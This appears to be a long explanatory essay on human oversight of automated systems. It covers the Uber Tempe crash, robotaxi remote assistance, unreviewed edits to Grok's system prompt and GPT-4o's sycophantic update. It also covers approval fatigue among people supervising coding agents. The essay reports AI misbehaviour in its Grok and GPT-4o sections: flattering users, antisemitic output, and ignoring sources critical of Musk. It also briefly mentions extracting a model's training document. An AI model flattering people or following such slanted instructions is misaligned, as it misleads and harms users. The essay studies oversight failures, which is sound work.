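Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

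The software used an object's type and earlier positions to predict where the object would go. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore had no record of her moving steadily across the road, although it had been tracking her for more than four seconds.

The software could recognise pedestrians, but its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, which it never did with Herzberg. Uber knew that people crossed this way. Its operators encountered them routinely, and the company had trained operators for such crossings on a closed course with motorised dummies.

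### One second without braking

Uber's engineers had also written a rule for emergencies. It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the force of gravity, or braking that built up faster than a set limit. The software then did the following:

- It held back the braking for one second, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over.
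- If braking within the limits could prevent a collision after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed.
- If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

The engineers wanted to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. This was reasonable, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months, though the NTSB does not say whether sudden braking caused any of those crashes. The last part of the rule is harder to defend. When a collision was unavoidable, the software would not brake hard just to make it less severe.

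The one-second delay was only part of the problem, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, immediate braking within the software's limits would have reduced the speed at impact from 39 mph to between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up. With the higher limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. To avoid hitting Herzberg, the software needed to recognise the danger sooner.

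Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking might have prevented the crash or slowed the car, but Uber had arranged for them to switch off whenever its software was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but an independent track test also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

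The software gave Vasquez no signal when the one-second delay began. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. An alert at the start of the delay might not have helped either, because when the car had warned her about 19 minutes earlier that it was handing back control, she took the wheel three seconds later. The rule could only work if the operator was already watching the road.

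Operators' attention depended on crews, shifts and supervision, which Uber's operations staff controlled. Somebody therefore needed to check whether the engineers could still assume that operators were watching when operations changed. But Uber's self-driving group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations also handled safety, but had no experience in safety management.

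### From two operators to one

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other, the "event tagger", followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes quicker to enter, and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. The company told investigators that this let it run more test cars. Vasquez had started her training as an event tagger and switched to working alone in October. According to Fortune (2019), some competitors, including General Motors' Cruise, kept two people in the car.

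The remaining operator had four tasks:

- watch the road and the software's behaviour
- keep both hands hovering above the wheel and a foot above the brake
- take over in an emergency
- record unusual events on the tablet

The NTSB accepted that the tablet simplified the notes, but found that the change gave one person more to do, including looking away from the road to use the screen. It also removed a second observer. The investigators described the colleague as a reminder of the operator's duties too, which may have mattered more in this case, because few people would watch television at the wheel with a co-worker beside them.

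Operators could drive for up to ten hours, with a break of 20 to 40 minutes after at most four and a half hours. Uber had no fatigue programme beyond a memo telling supervisors that tired operators could go home without punishment. The NTSB criticised this but found no evidence that Vasquez, who had been driving for about 45 minutes, was tired.

A camera in each car faced the driver's seat, so Uber could have checked whether its operators were paying attention. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported an offence. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Finding so many with so few checks gave Uber good reason to expect more, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez. The investigators concluded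 that Uber could monitor its operators but seldom did, and that leaving operators alone in the car made this lack of oversight worse.

Vasquez had completed the same 11-mile loop 73 times with the software driving. Attention is known to decline during long, uneventful monitoring of this sort. She could note the software's mistakes but could not change its rules. Uber gave her an award for her work in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, but nobody seems to have measured whether she was watching the road.

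### What Vasquez did

The monotony of the job does not fully explain Vasquez's distraction. Her account began streaming the show at 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road, and was still streaming when the car hit Herzberg at 9:58. So she had arranged the distraction in advance, despite a company rule she had learned in training and a state law against watching video at the wheel.

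While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. On the previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road, long enough for a car to travel a third of a mile at 45 mph. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Herzberg becomes visible in the car's video only two seconds before impact, which seems to support her, but the camera made the road look darker than it was. When police re-created the scene at night, an officer driving the same car slowly could see a person with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, and would probably have avoided the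 collision or made it less severe.

Vasquez also told the investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been using the tablet. The tablet's data showed that she had last used it about 19 minutes before the crash.

### A guilty plea and no charge against the company

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision and a lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as contributing factors. Herzberg had taken methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgement.

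*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, says that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The case lasted more than five years for Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. BusinessLIVE (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

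The law journal article asks whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. But Vasquez's main duty was to watch the road, which would have given her several seconds to respond. She needed to respond instantly because she had been looking at her phone. A better question is whether Uber could reasonably expect a lone operator to keep watching for hours with almost no checks.

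### The moral crumple zone

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names a pattern of misplaced blame that can follow such accidents. A person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who remain legally responsible for a flight even while software controls the plane. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, a repost of an Observer newspaper column, puts Uber's safety driver in the same position.

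The obvious objection is that Vasquez had a great deal of control. She could take over from the software at once by touching the brake or turning the wheel, and she could have saved Herzberg by doing the central task of her job. Elish's description would much better fit an operator who watched closely but braked too late because the software swerved unexpectedly. Vasquez met two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, since she had the power to stop the car and a clear view of the road. The job made self-control difficult, but it is hard to blame the job alone for dozens of deliberate glances at a television show.

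She had no control, however, over the arrangements that made her lapse so dangerous. Other people had switched off Volvo's braking, written the one-second delay, removed her colleague and left the camera recordings unwatched. A more careful operator would probably have saved Herzberg that evening, but the next inattentive operator would have worked under the same arrangements. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the events were predictable "except for the exact time and place".

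Elish's idea therefore describes the punishment better than the operator. Vasquez deserved blame, but that did not reduce Uber's. A criminal case against one person is poorly suited to showing this, because the court must decide whether the defendant broke the law and need not examine who decided to leave her alone in the car.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed that December with a second person back in the car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time behind the wheel to four hours a shift, with a break after two. It set up a separate safety department, and any employee could now ask for testing to stop.

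The engineers shortened the one-second delay in stages, checking the effects, and then removed it. They let the software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. They also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed, and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber and Volvo resolved the radar and braking conflicts, so Volvo's safety system could stay on.

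Uber reported no increase in false alarms, which the delay had been meant to prevent. This is encouraging but is only limited evidence about driving at 45 mph, where the software has less time to confirm a hazard. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber had known about most of these weaknesses or could have found them, and it fixed them within nine months once somebody had the authority and time to do so.

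### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Many driverless taxis no longer have anyone behind the wheel. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the world's commercial fleet more than doubled in 2025 to about 8,000 vehicles. Companies employ remote assistants to help these cars in unusual situations, such as when a street is blocked.

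In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they organise this work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, answered in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Others, including May Mobility, Tesla and Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, replied separately.

| Company | What remote assistants may do | Published hours or staffing |
|---|---|---|
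| Aurora | Give advice, but never drive | 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve moves outside the car's normal limits, but never drive | Shifts of 7¾ hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the car's path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Typically 7½ hours of active work, with two short breaks and lunch |
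| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths; a specialist team can also move a stopped car at 2 mph | About 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars |

Waymo had never used its 2 mph tool outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). When a car sends a request, the next available assistant qualified to handle it replies, and the exchange usually lasts seconds. Assistants do not watch particular cars, so they avoid the long monitoring that Uber asked of Vasquez. May Mobility goes further in guarding against distraction by keeping phones out of reach and blocking video streaming on its workstations.

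But an assistant who waits for requests can help only if the software detects that it needs help. In Tempe the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote assistant would have learned of Herzberg too late. Waymo accepts this limit and says that requests are not meant for avoiding collisions as they develop. The car has to avoid those alone, so engineers are responsible for something Uber had left to its operator.

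Waymo's figures work out at about 43 cars per assistant. Human Progress takes this ratio as proof that the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone, and contrasts it with the roughly three cars per remote operator that Chinese regulators long required, a rule they have since loosened. The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same staffing could also serve cars that ask for help several times on every trip. Waymo (2026) reports over 400,000 rides a week, about 34 an hour for each assistant on duty. An assistant who spent 30 seconds on each request could answer 120 an hour, or about three and a half per ride.

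The number of requests would settle the matter, but all seven companies refused to disclose it, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo does say its cars resolve most requests themselves before an assistant answers.

The companies also assured the senator that their software would reject dangerous advice. His office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information. Waymo's software failed to catch the assistant's mistake, whereas Uber's software in Tempe relied on a person to catch its errors.

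It is unclear who would answer for a death caused this way. Nuro, another of the seven, calls its software the vehicle's "only driver and operator", and Waymo says its software is responsible for all real-time driving. These statements cover who performs which tasks, but not who would pay damages or face charges. The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked safety officials to investigate the practice.

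After a crash, investigators would find plenty of evidence about the remote assistant. Aurora links each recorded session to an individual's user account, and May Mobility records its assistants' screens throughout their shifts. The companies use these records for training and safety reviews. But several of them treat their internal policies on remote assistance as trade secrets, so the public may learn what an assistant clicked long before it learns who wrote the rules for when a car should request help.

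## Grok's instructions: who may change the written rules of a chatbot

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, xAI, answers questions in an app and replies to posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI began publishing Grok's instructions in May 2025, but not the names of the people who write them. In February 2025, a change to the instructions made Grok ignore sources critical of Musk. Another change in May made it bring up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball, and a third in July made it praise Hitler. xAI blamed employees for the first two changes and a software update for the third.

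### Rules that anyone can write

A system prompt is the plain-language instructions that a company places before every conversation with its chatbot. Users don't normally see it, but it influences the chatbot's answers along with what they type. A shop could add "Do not recommend products we don't sell" to its customer-service chatbot's system prompt, and the rule would apply to every customer from then on.

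A system prompt makes a chatbot's rules very simple to change, since this only requires editing text. DEC's recruits needed about three months to become proficient in the language of R1's rules, but at a chatbot company, anyone who can write a clear sentence and has permission to edit the prompt can change a product that millions of people use.

Testing the sentence is much harder. R1 applied a rule only when certain conditions held, so McDermott could usually find the rule behind a mistake. A sentence in a system prompt may affect any answer. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok's published instructions told it to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". These instructions may have been meant for political disputes, but their wording does not limit them to politics. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, says in NPR's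 *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not "precisely understand their system prompts", because they are still predicting the next word. Whoever writes a rule therefore has to try it out and read the answers.

A small trial can miss rare faults, as with DEC's 50 test orders. A sentence that causes an offensive answer in one conversation out of 1,000 has about an 82% chance of passing a test of 200 conversations. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day, about 1,000 of them will include offensive answers on the first day. Automated tests can cover far more conversations, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as a bad answer.

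### February 2025: an edit without a second opinion

In February an xAI employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore all sources that "mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Users found it because xAI let them read the prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company removed the instruction as soon as people pointed it out. Press reports call the episode brief but do not give the date of the edit.

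Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk was not involved. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change. Either they saw the edit and let it through, or it went live before they looked. In both cases the fault lay partly in how xAI organised the review, so the employee's unfamiliarity with the company's culture does not fully explain what happened.

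Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should" because open prompts had let the public catch the error. Openness probably did shorten the episode, but it left users to review the rule after it had taken effect. This rule was also unusually easy to spot because it named the company's owner. The trouble in July came from a bland sentence about tone, which few readers would have objected to.

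### May 2025: an edit at 3:15 in the morning

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, somebody at xAI changed Grok's prompt again. The company said the edit "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". When people asked about video games or the name of a streaming service, Grok began telling them about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk often posts about.

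Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got the same talking points. Because the answers were nearly identical each time, she concluded that someone had instructed Grok to give them and had mistakenly made them appear far more often than intended. She was inferring this from outside the company, but her conclusion fits xAI's description of the edit.

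Users noticed the problem first. It lasted a few hours, according to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, and The Decoder reports that xAI restored the earlier prompt. Nearly two days after the edit, the company said that the change had "circumvented" its review process, a stronger admission than the one in February. The review was not a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, because at least one person could get around it. heise points out that the company did not explain how anyone had obtained such access or why nobody had noticed at first.

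xAI announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, on duty day and night, to deal with bad answers that its automated systems had missed, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes.

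### July 2025: old instructions return

The next, much worse failure began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated code that fed into Grok's replies on X. The company said the update unexpectedly brought back outdated instructions. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated an antisemitic trope. Members of Congress later counted more than 100 uses of the trope in an hour.

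xAI's statement, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces, says that staff noticed the answers on the morning of 8 July. They ran experiments known as ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changes, and traced it to three passages. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The last told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

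The instruction about tone would suit a chatbot that replies to jokes and football chat, but in a thread full of neo-Nazi posts it led Grok to write another neo-Nazi post. A reviewer who only read the instruction could easily have approved it, and would have needed to test it on hostile conversations to see the danger.

NPR gives a different account, reporting that xAI had added another instruction over the preceding weekend, which told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. The company removed that sentence on Tuesday 8 July, but it is not among the three passages in the later statement. Musk also said that Grok had been too compliant with users. Then, according to Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was too much "garbage" in the underlying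 model. Several of these causes may have combined, in which case restoring one sentence or deleting another would not have fully fixed the problem.

The faulty update was live for 16 hours, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. on 8 July. If staff noticed the answers by noon, Grok kept posting for at least three more hours. xAI did not name the person who made the update or say which review it had passed. The company may have required a review of every edit to the prompt and still missed this change, because the update reloaded sentences written earlier.

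### What became of the three remedies

xAI's published prompts were an incomplete record. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, looked for the passage about political correctness in the history of those prompts and did not find it. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

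Publication worked better a few days later. Users had found that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when asked for its own. xAI instructed it to rely on independent analysis instead, and Willison could link to the exact edit. The collection was still public in October 2025, when xAI described it as covering both the chat assistant and the bot on X. Publishing instructions lets outsiders inspect them only if the company posts the text actually in use.

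There is less evidence about the review requirement. In *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), 16 members of Congress asked xAI which checks it had introduced after May and whether it had followed a different process in July. xAI did not blame the July failure on an unauthorised edit, which is weak evidence that the new checks stopped employees from acting alone but does not show whether the reviewers caught bad sentences. Musk also spent hours with the system prompt, and a review protects the public from a bad edit by the owner only if an employee can refuse it.

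The monitoring team that xAI promised had the hardest job because its members, like Uber's operators, had to keep watch through long, uneventful periods, some of them overnight. In July, two months after xAI promised continuous monitoring, the bad answers began late in the evening and staff did not see them until the next morning. Either the team was not yet working or it missed them.

Outsiders continued to report failures in Grok that a monitoring team should have found. Around the end of 2025, users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. *Grok stories*, by Masnick and Bode, reports that Musk at one point joined in the trend with a picture of himself, then warned that people who misused Grok would face consequences. By July 2026 several people were suing xAI over such images. In August 2026 users reported nonsensical replies while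 xAI said its services were operational, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). None of these events shows that another employee bypassed a review.

Employees can also report problems, if it is safe for them to do so. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* describes a June 2026 lawsuit by an engineer who says he repeatedly raised concerns about Grok's safety and discriminatory bias before xAI fired him. If his allegations are true, xAI fired him for doing part of an overseer's work.

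### Two longer rule books

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of xAI's competitors, have written much longer documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec and published a first draft in May 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Both companies use these documents to guide training, so a change to the text takes longer to affect the chatbot than an edit to a system prompt does. The delay gives people time to object and run tests, but it also slows repairs.

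OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at the company can comment on the document or propose a change. Dozens of employees have contributed text. The company's reason is that no one can keep all of the model's behaviour, its training and the consequences in mind, a problem XCON's maintainers also faced. The company revises the document in response to problems in use, ambiguities that staff find during testing, changes in safety policy and new products. Under the Model Spec, developers and individual users may override many default behaviours with their own instructions, but not the hard limits.

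Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) credits the philosopher Amanda Askell with most of the text and Joe Carlsmith with significant parts of many sections. Several Claude models commented on drafts and wrote some first versions. The outside commenters include a Catholic bishop and a law professor. The constitution mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to new situations. Explaining reasons may make the document more adaptable, but it leaves testers with fewer clear cases of a broken rule.

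| | Grok's system prompt | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it | Unnamed employees, and at least once Musk | Dozens of employees | Mainly Askell, with Carlsmith and others |
| Who comments | The public, after publication | Any employee, and the public | Named colleagues, 17 named outsiders and several Claude models |
| Who approves changes | Unnamed reviewers | A "broad set" of people from different departments | Not stated |
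| When a change takes effect | As soon as it goes live | Mostly after further training | Mostly after further training |
| How outsiders see versions | GitHub, copied by hand in July 2025 | GitHub and a dedicated website | Anthropic's website, with a dated edition from January 2026 |

The row on approval is the vaguest. OpenAI says that real consensus is often possible, but it doesn't say who decides when it isn't. Askell still led the team that shapes Claude's character in October 2026, according to *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), which makes her the closest to a publicly known rule owner at any of the three companies. But a rule owner may not have the final say. A critic suggests in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic should promise always to consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model before changing the document, and to say publicly when it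 overrules either of them.

### Testers who could not stop a launch

A good written rule doesn't help much if the person who approves a release can ignore signs that the model is breaking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, although OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged this. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

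The cause lay mainly in training. Models learn from reward signals, scores that make high-rated answers more likely, and OpenAI had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, probably weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

Before the launch, the model did well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers, whose job was to talk with the model and judge its behaviour, said that it "felt" slightly off. They had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for it. The company relied on the favourable results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

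The user trial was particularly unsuited to finding this fault, because people who enjoy flattery rate flattering answers highly. The testers were independent of that bias, but they could only advise, while a failed safety test could block a release. They had some of the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, but not the causal power. Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to follow the measurements over the testers' advice.

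The approver's position has some merit. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and a company that stopped every launch because somebody disliked the tone might release very little. Giving each tester a veto would also put pressure on testers to keep quiet. A more modest arrangement would let testers delay a launch until someone had investigated their doubt, and would require the approver to record the reason for going ahead. OpenAI promised a step in this direction by letting problems of behaviour and personality block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. In that promise, OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who weighs their objections.

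The company then watched the model for two days and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the old model, which took about 24 hours. A system prompt can be changed quickly, which is useful in an emergency but risky on an ordinary day. The original prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

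### What outsiders cannot check

Nearly everything known about these jobs comes from the employers. xAI is the only source for the claim that the employees who made the edits in February and May acted alone. An "unauthorised" edit could be one that nobody else knew about, or one that a manager had casually agreed to without following the procedure. A record of who proposed, reviewed and released each change would show which it was, but xAI has published prompts without naming the reviewers.

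Asking a chatbot for its instructions is not a reliable way to learn them. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version, refused to show its system prompt. Willison first thought the restriction was deliberate, then noted that it might be a display fault, and that any text the model did produce might have come from a search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. Late in 2025 Richard Weiss did get Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values, weeks before Anthropic published the constitution. Even then, *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts, confirmation that Anthropic had used the document in training came from Askell.

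The companies' accounts also omit how many prompt edits a reviewer handles in a day, how long each review takes, and whether xAI's night team can switch Grok off without contacting a manager. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers are overloaded or whether the monitors have any power to act on what they see.

OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise objectivity, which would rule out an edit like the one that protected Musk and Trump in February. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found in July of that year that OpenAI did not disclose the system prompts of its most advanced models. ChatGPT's users therefore had to trust that its prompt contained no sentence like the one about Musk, which readers of Grok's prompt could see.

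## AI agents at work: when every employee sets permissions and approves actions

At xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, a fairly small number of employees write the rules for chatbots that millions of people use. With AI agents, many more people do this work, because each user can decide what their agent may do. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a company's accounts. The user gives it a goal, and it plans the steps, carries them out, checks the results and revises the plan. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent might spend half an hour reading forty files, editing three and running the tests until they pass.

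Most of the evidence about supervising agents comes from programmers, who adopted them early. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

### A permission list and the approvals it creates

The user of a coding agent can usually set four kinds of rule:

- actions the agent may take without asking
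- actions that need the user's approval each time
- actions the agent may never take
- standing instructions, a file in ordinary language that the agent reads before each task, with sentences such as "Never change the billing code"

Permissions are settings that the software around the model enforces. Standing instructions, like a system prompt, influence the model but can't block its actions. Writing either kind of rule is anticipatory oversight, as long as the user keeps revising it.

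Suppose a developer's agent has this list on an ordinary day:

| Action | Rule | Times a day | Approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | Allowed | 400 | 0 |
| Edit project files | Needs approval | 30 | 30 |
| Run the project's tests | Needs approval | 60 | 60 |
| Run other commands | Needs approval | 50 | 50 |
| Install outside software | Needs approval | 5 | 5 |
| Send changes to the team's shared code | Needs approval | 5 | 5 |
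| Open the file of passwords | Forbidden | 0 | 0 |

The list adds up to 150 approvals, or one every 2.4 minutes over six working hours. At 20 seconds each, they take 50 minutes, not counting the time the developer needs to refocus on other work.

A broader rule, "run any command without asking", would remove 120 of the 150, because running tests, installing software and sending changes all happen through commands. But a command can do almost anything the developer can do on that computer, including deleting files. The rule may also weaken the ban on opening the password file, because the ban stops the agent's own file reader but perhaps not a program that the agent writes and runs.

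A narrower rule that allows only the project's tests would remove 60 approvals at much less risk. Some risk remains because the agent writes some of those tests, but the developer sees each edit before it takes effect.

Either change takes a few seconds, and in many workplaces no one else has to approve it. The developer is then rule owner, approver, overseer and reviewer at once.

### How carefully people approve

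Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The figures are Anthropic's own, and the company released them to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

The 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably for harmless commands that a careful person would also approve. An experiment gives better evidence. Through a research firm, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when they had already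 answered 50 or more requests. The developer with 150 approvals a day would reach that point after two hours.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing in a disaster, and people may be more careful with their own files. That doesn't explain why refusals fell during a session, since the projects weren't the testers' own at the start either.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue". Many users avoid it by writing broad rules. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules let any program in a general-purpose programming language run, which in practice allows nearly everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

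People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic studied millions of interactions for an earlier report, published in February 2026. New users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder reports that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes the difference as small. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users change from a gate, approving actions in advance, to a switch, interrupting the agent while it works.

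Growing trust is only one possible reason. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the report, points out that Claude Code at the time asked users to approve every action by default, so some may have been changing a setting they never wanted. Users who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026. Of the 203 who answered, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers who closely checked most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely to often approve some type of action without close review (61%, against 67% of the others). Approving an action differs from reviewing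 code because the developer has to predict what the action will do, whereas code can be studied for as long as needed.

Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Companies should probably not expect much from warnings and training. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code looked more closely at several of the riskiest types of action, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

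The survey measures what people say they do. Approving a familiar command at a glance can also be reasonable. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents finished too quickly, and the remaining developers are not a representative sample. Only 20% of them logged or audited their agents' actions, so most could not easily have found out later what they had approved.

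### Seventeen developers describe their methods

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) describe oversight as starting well before the first approval in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it act, and reviewing the result.

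The developers varied most in how much they set up beforehand. One kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete. Another constantly improved the instruction file and called it "the most important asset". A third used the default settings and had hardly looked at the alternatives. The developers put considerable effort into planning. They split large jobs into small ones they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the hardest few lines themselves to show the agent what they wanted.

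The developers rarely watched the agent work. Small tasks finished quickly, and correcting an agent halfway through often failed, so it was easier to stop it and start again with a better prompt. They did most of their checking at the end, and they took shortcuts. Some read the agent's plan instead of its code, which works only if the agent followed the plan. Others relied on passing tests, whose quality depends on the person or agent who wrote them. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two models can make the same mistake.

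Some people cut corners, but one developer who worked on large shared systems read and approved every line, because colleagues would later make decisions that depended on the developer knowing what each line did. People were much more relaxed about prototypes that nobody would keep.

Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The agents of mid-2025 also handled shorter tasks than current ones. A developer who leaves an agent running overnight can't assume the task is too small to go badly wrong.

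### Tired supervisors and the number of agents

Agents reduce some of the effort of work but add the effort of supervising them. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% of developers agreed that agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both. The most demanding parts of supervision were understanding code they had not written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%). One respondent wrote that moving from writing code to reviewing it "changes how engineering fatigue feels over a long work week".

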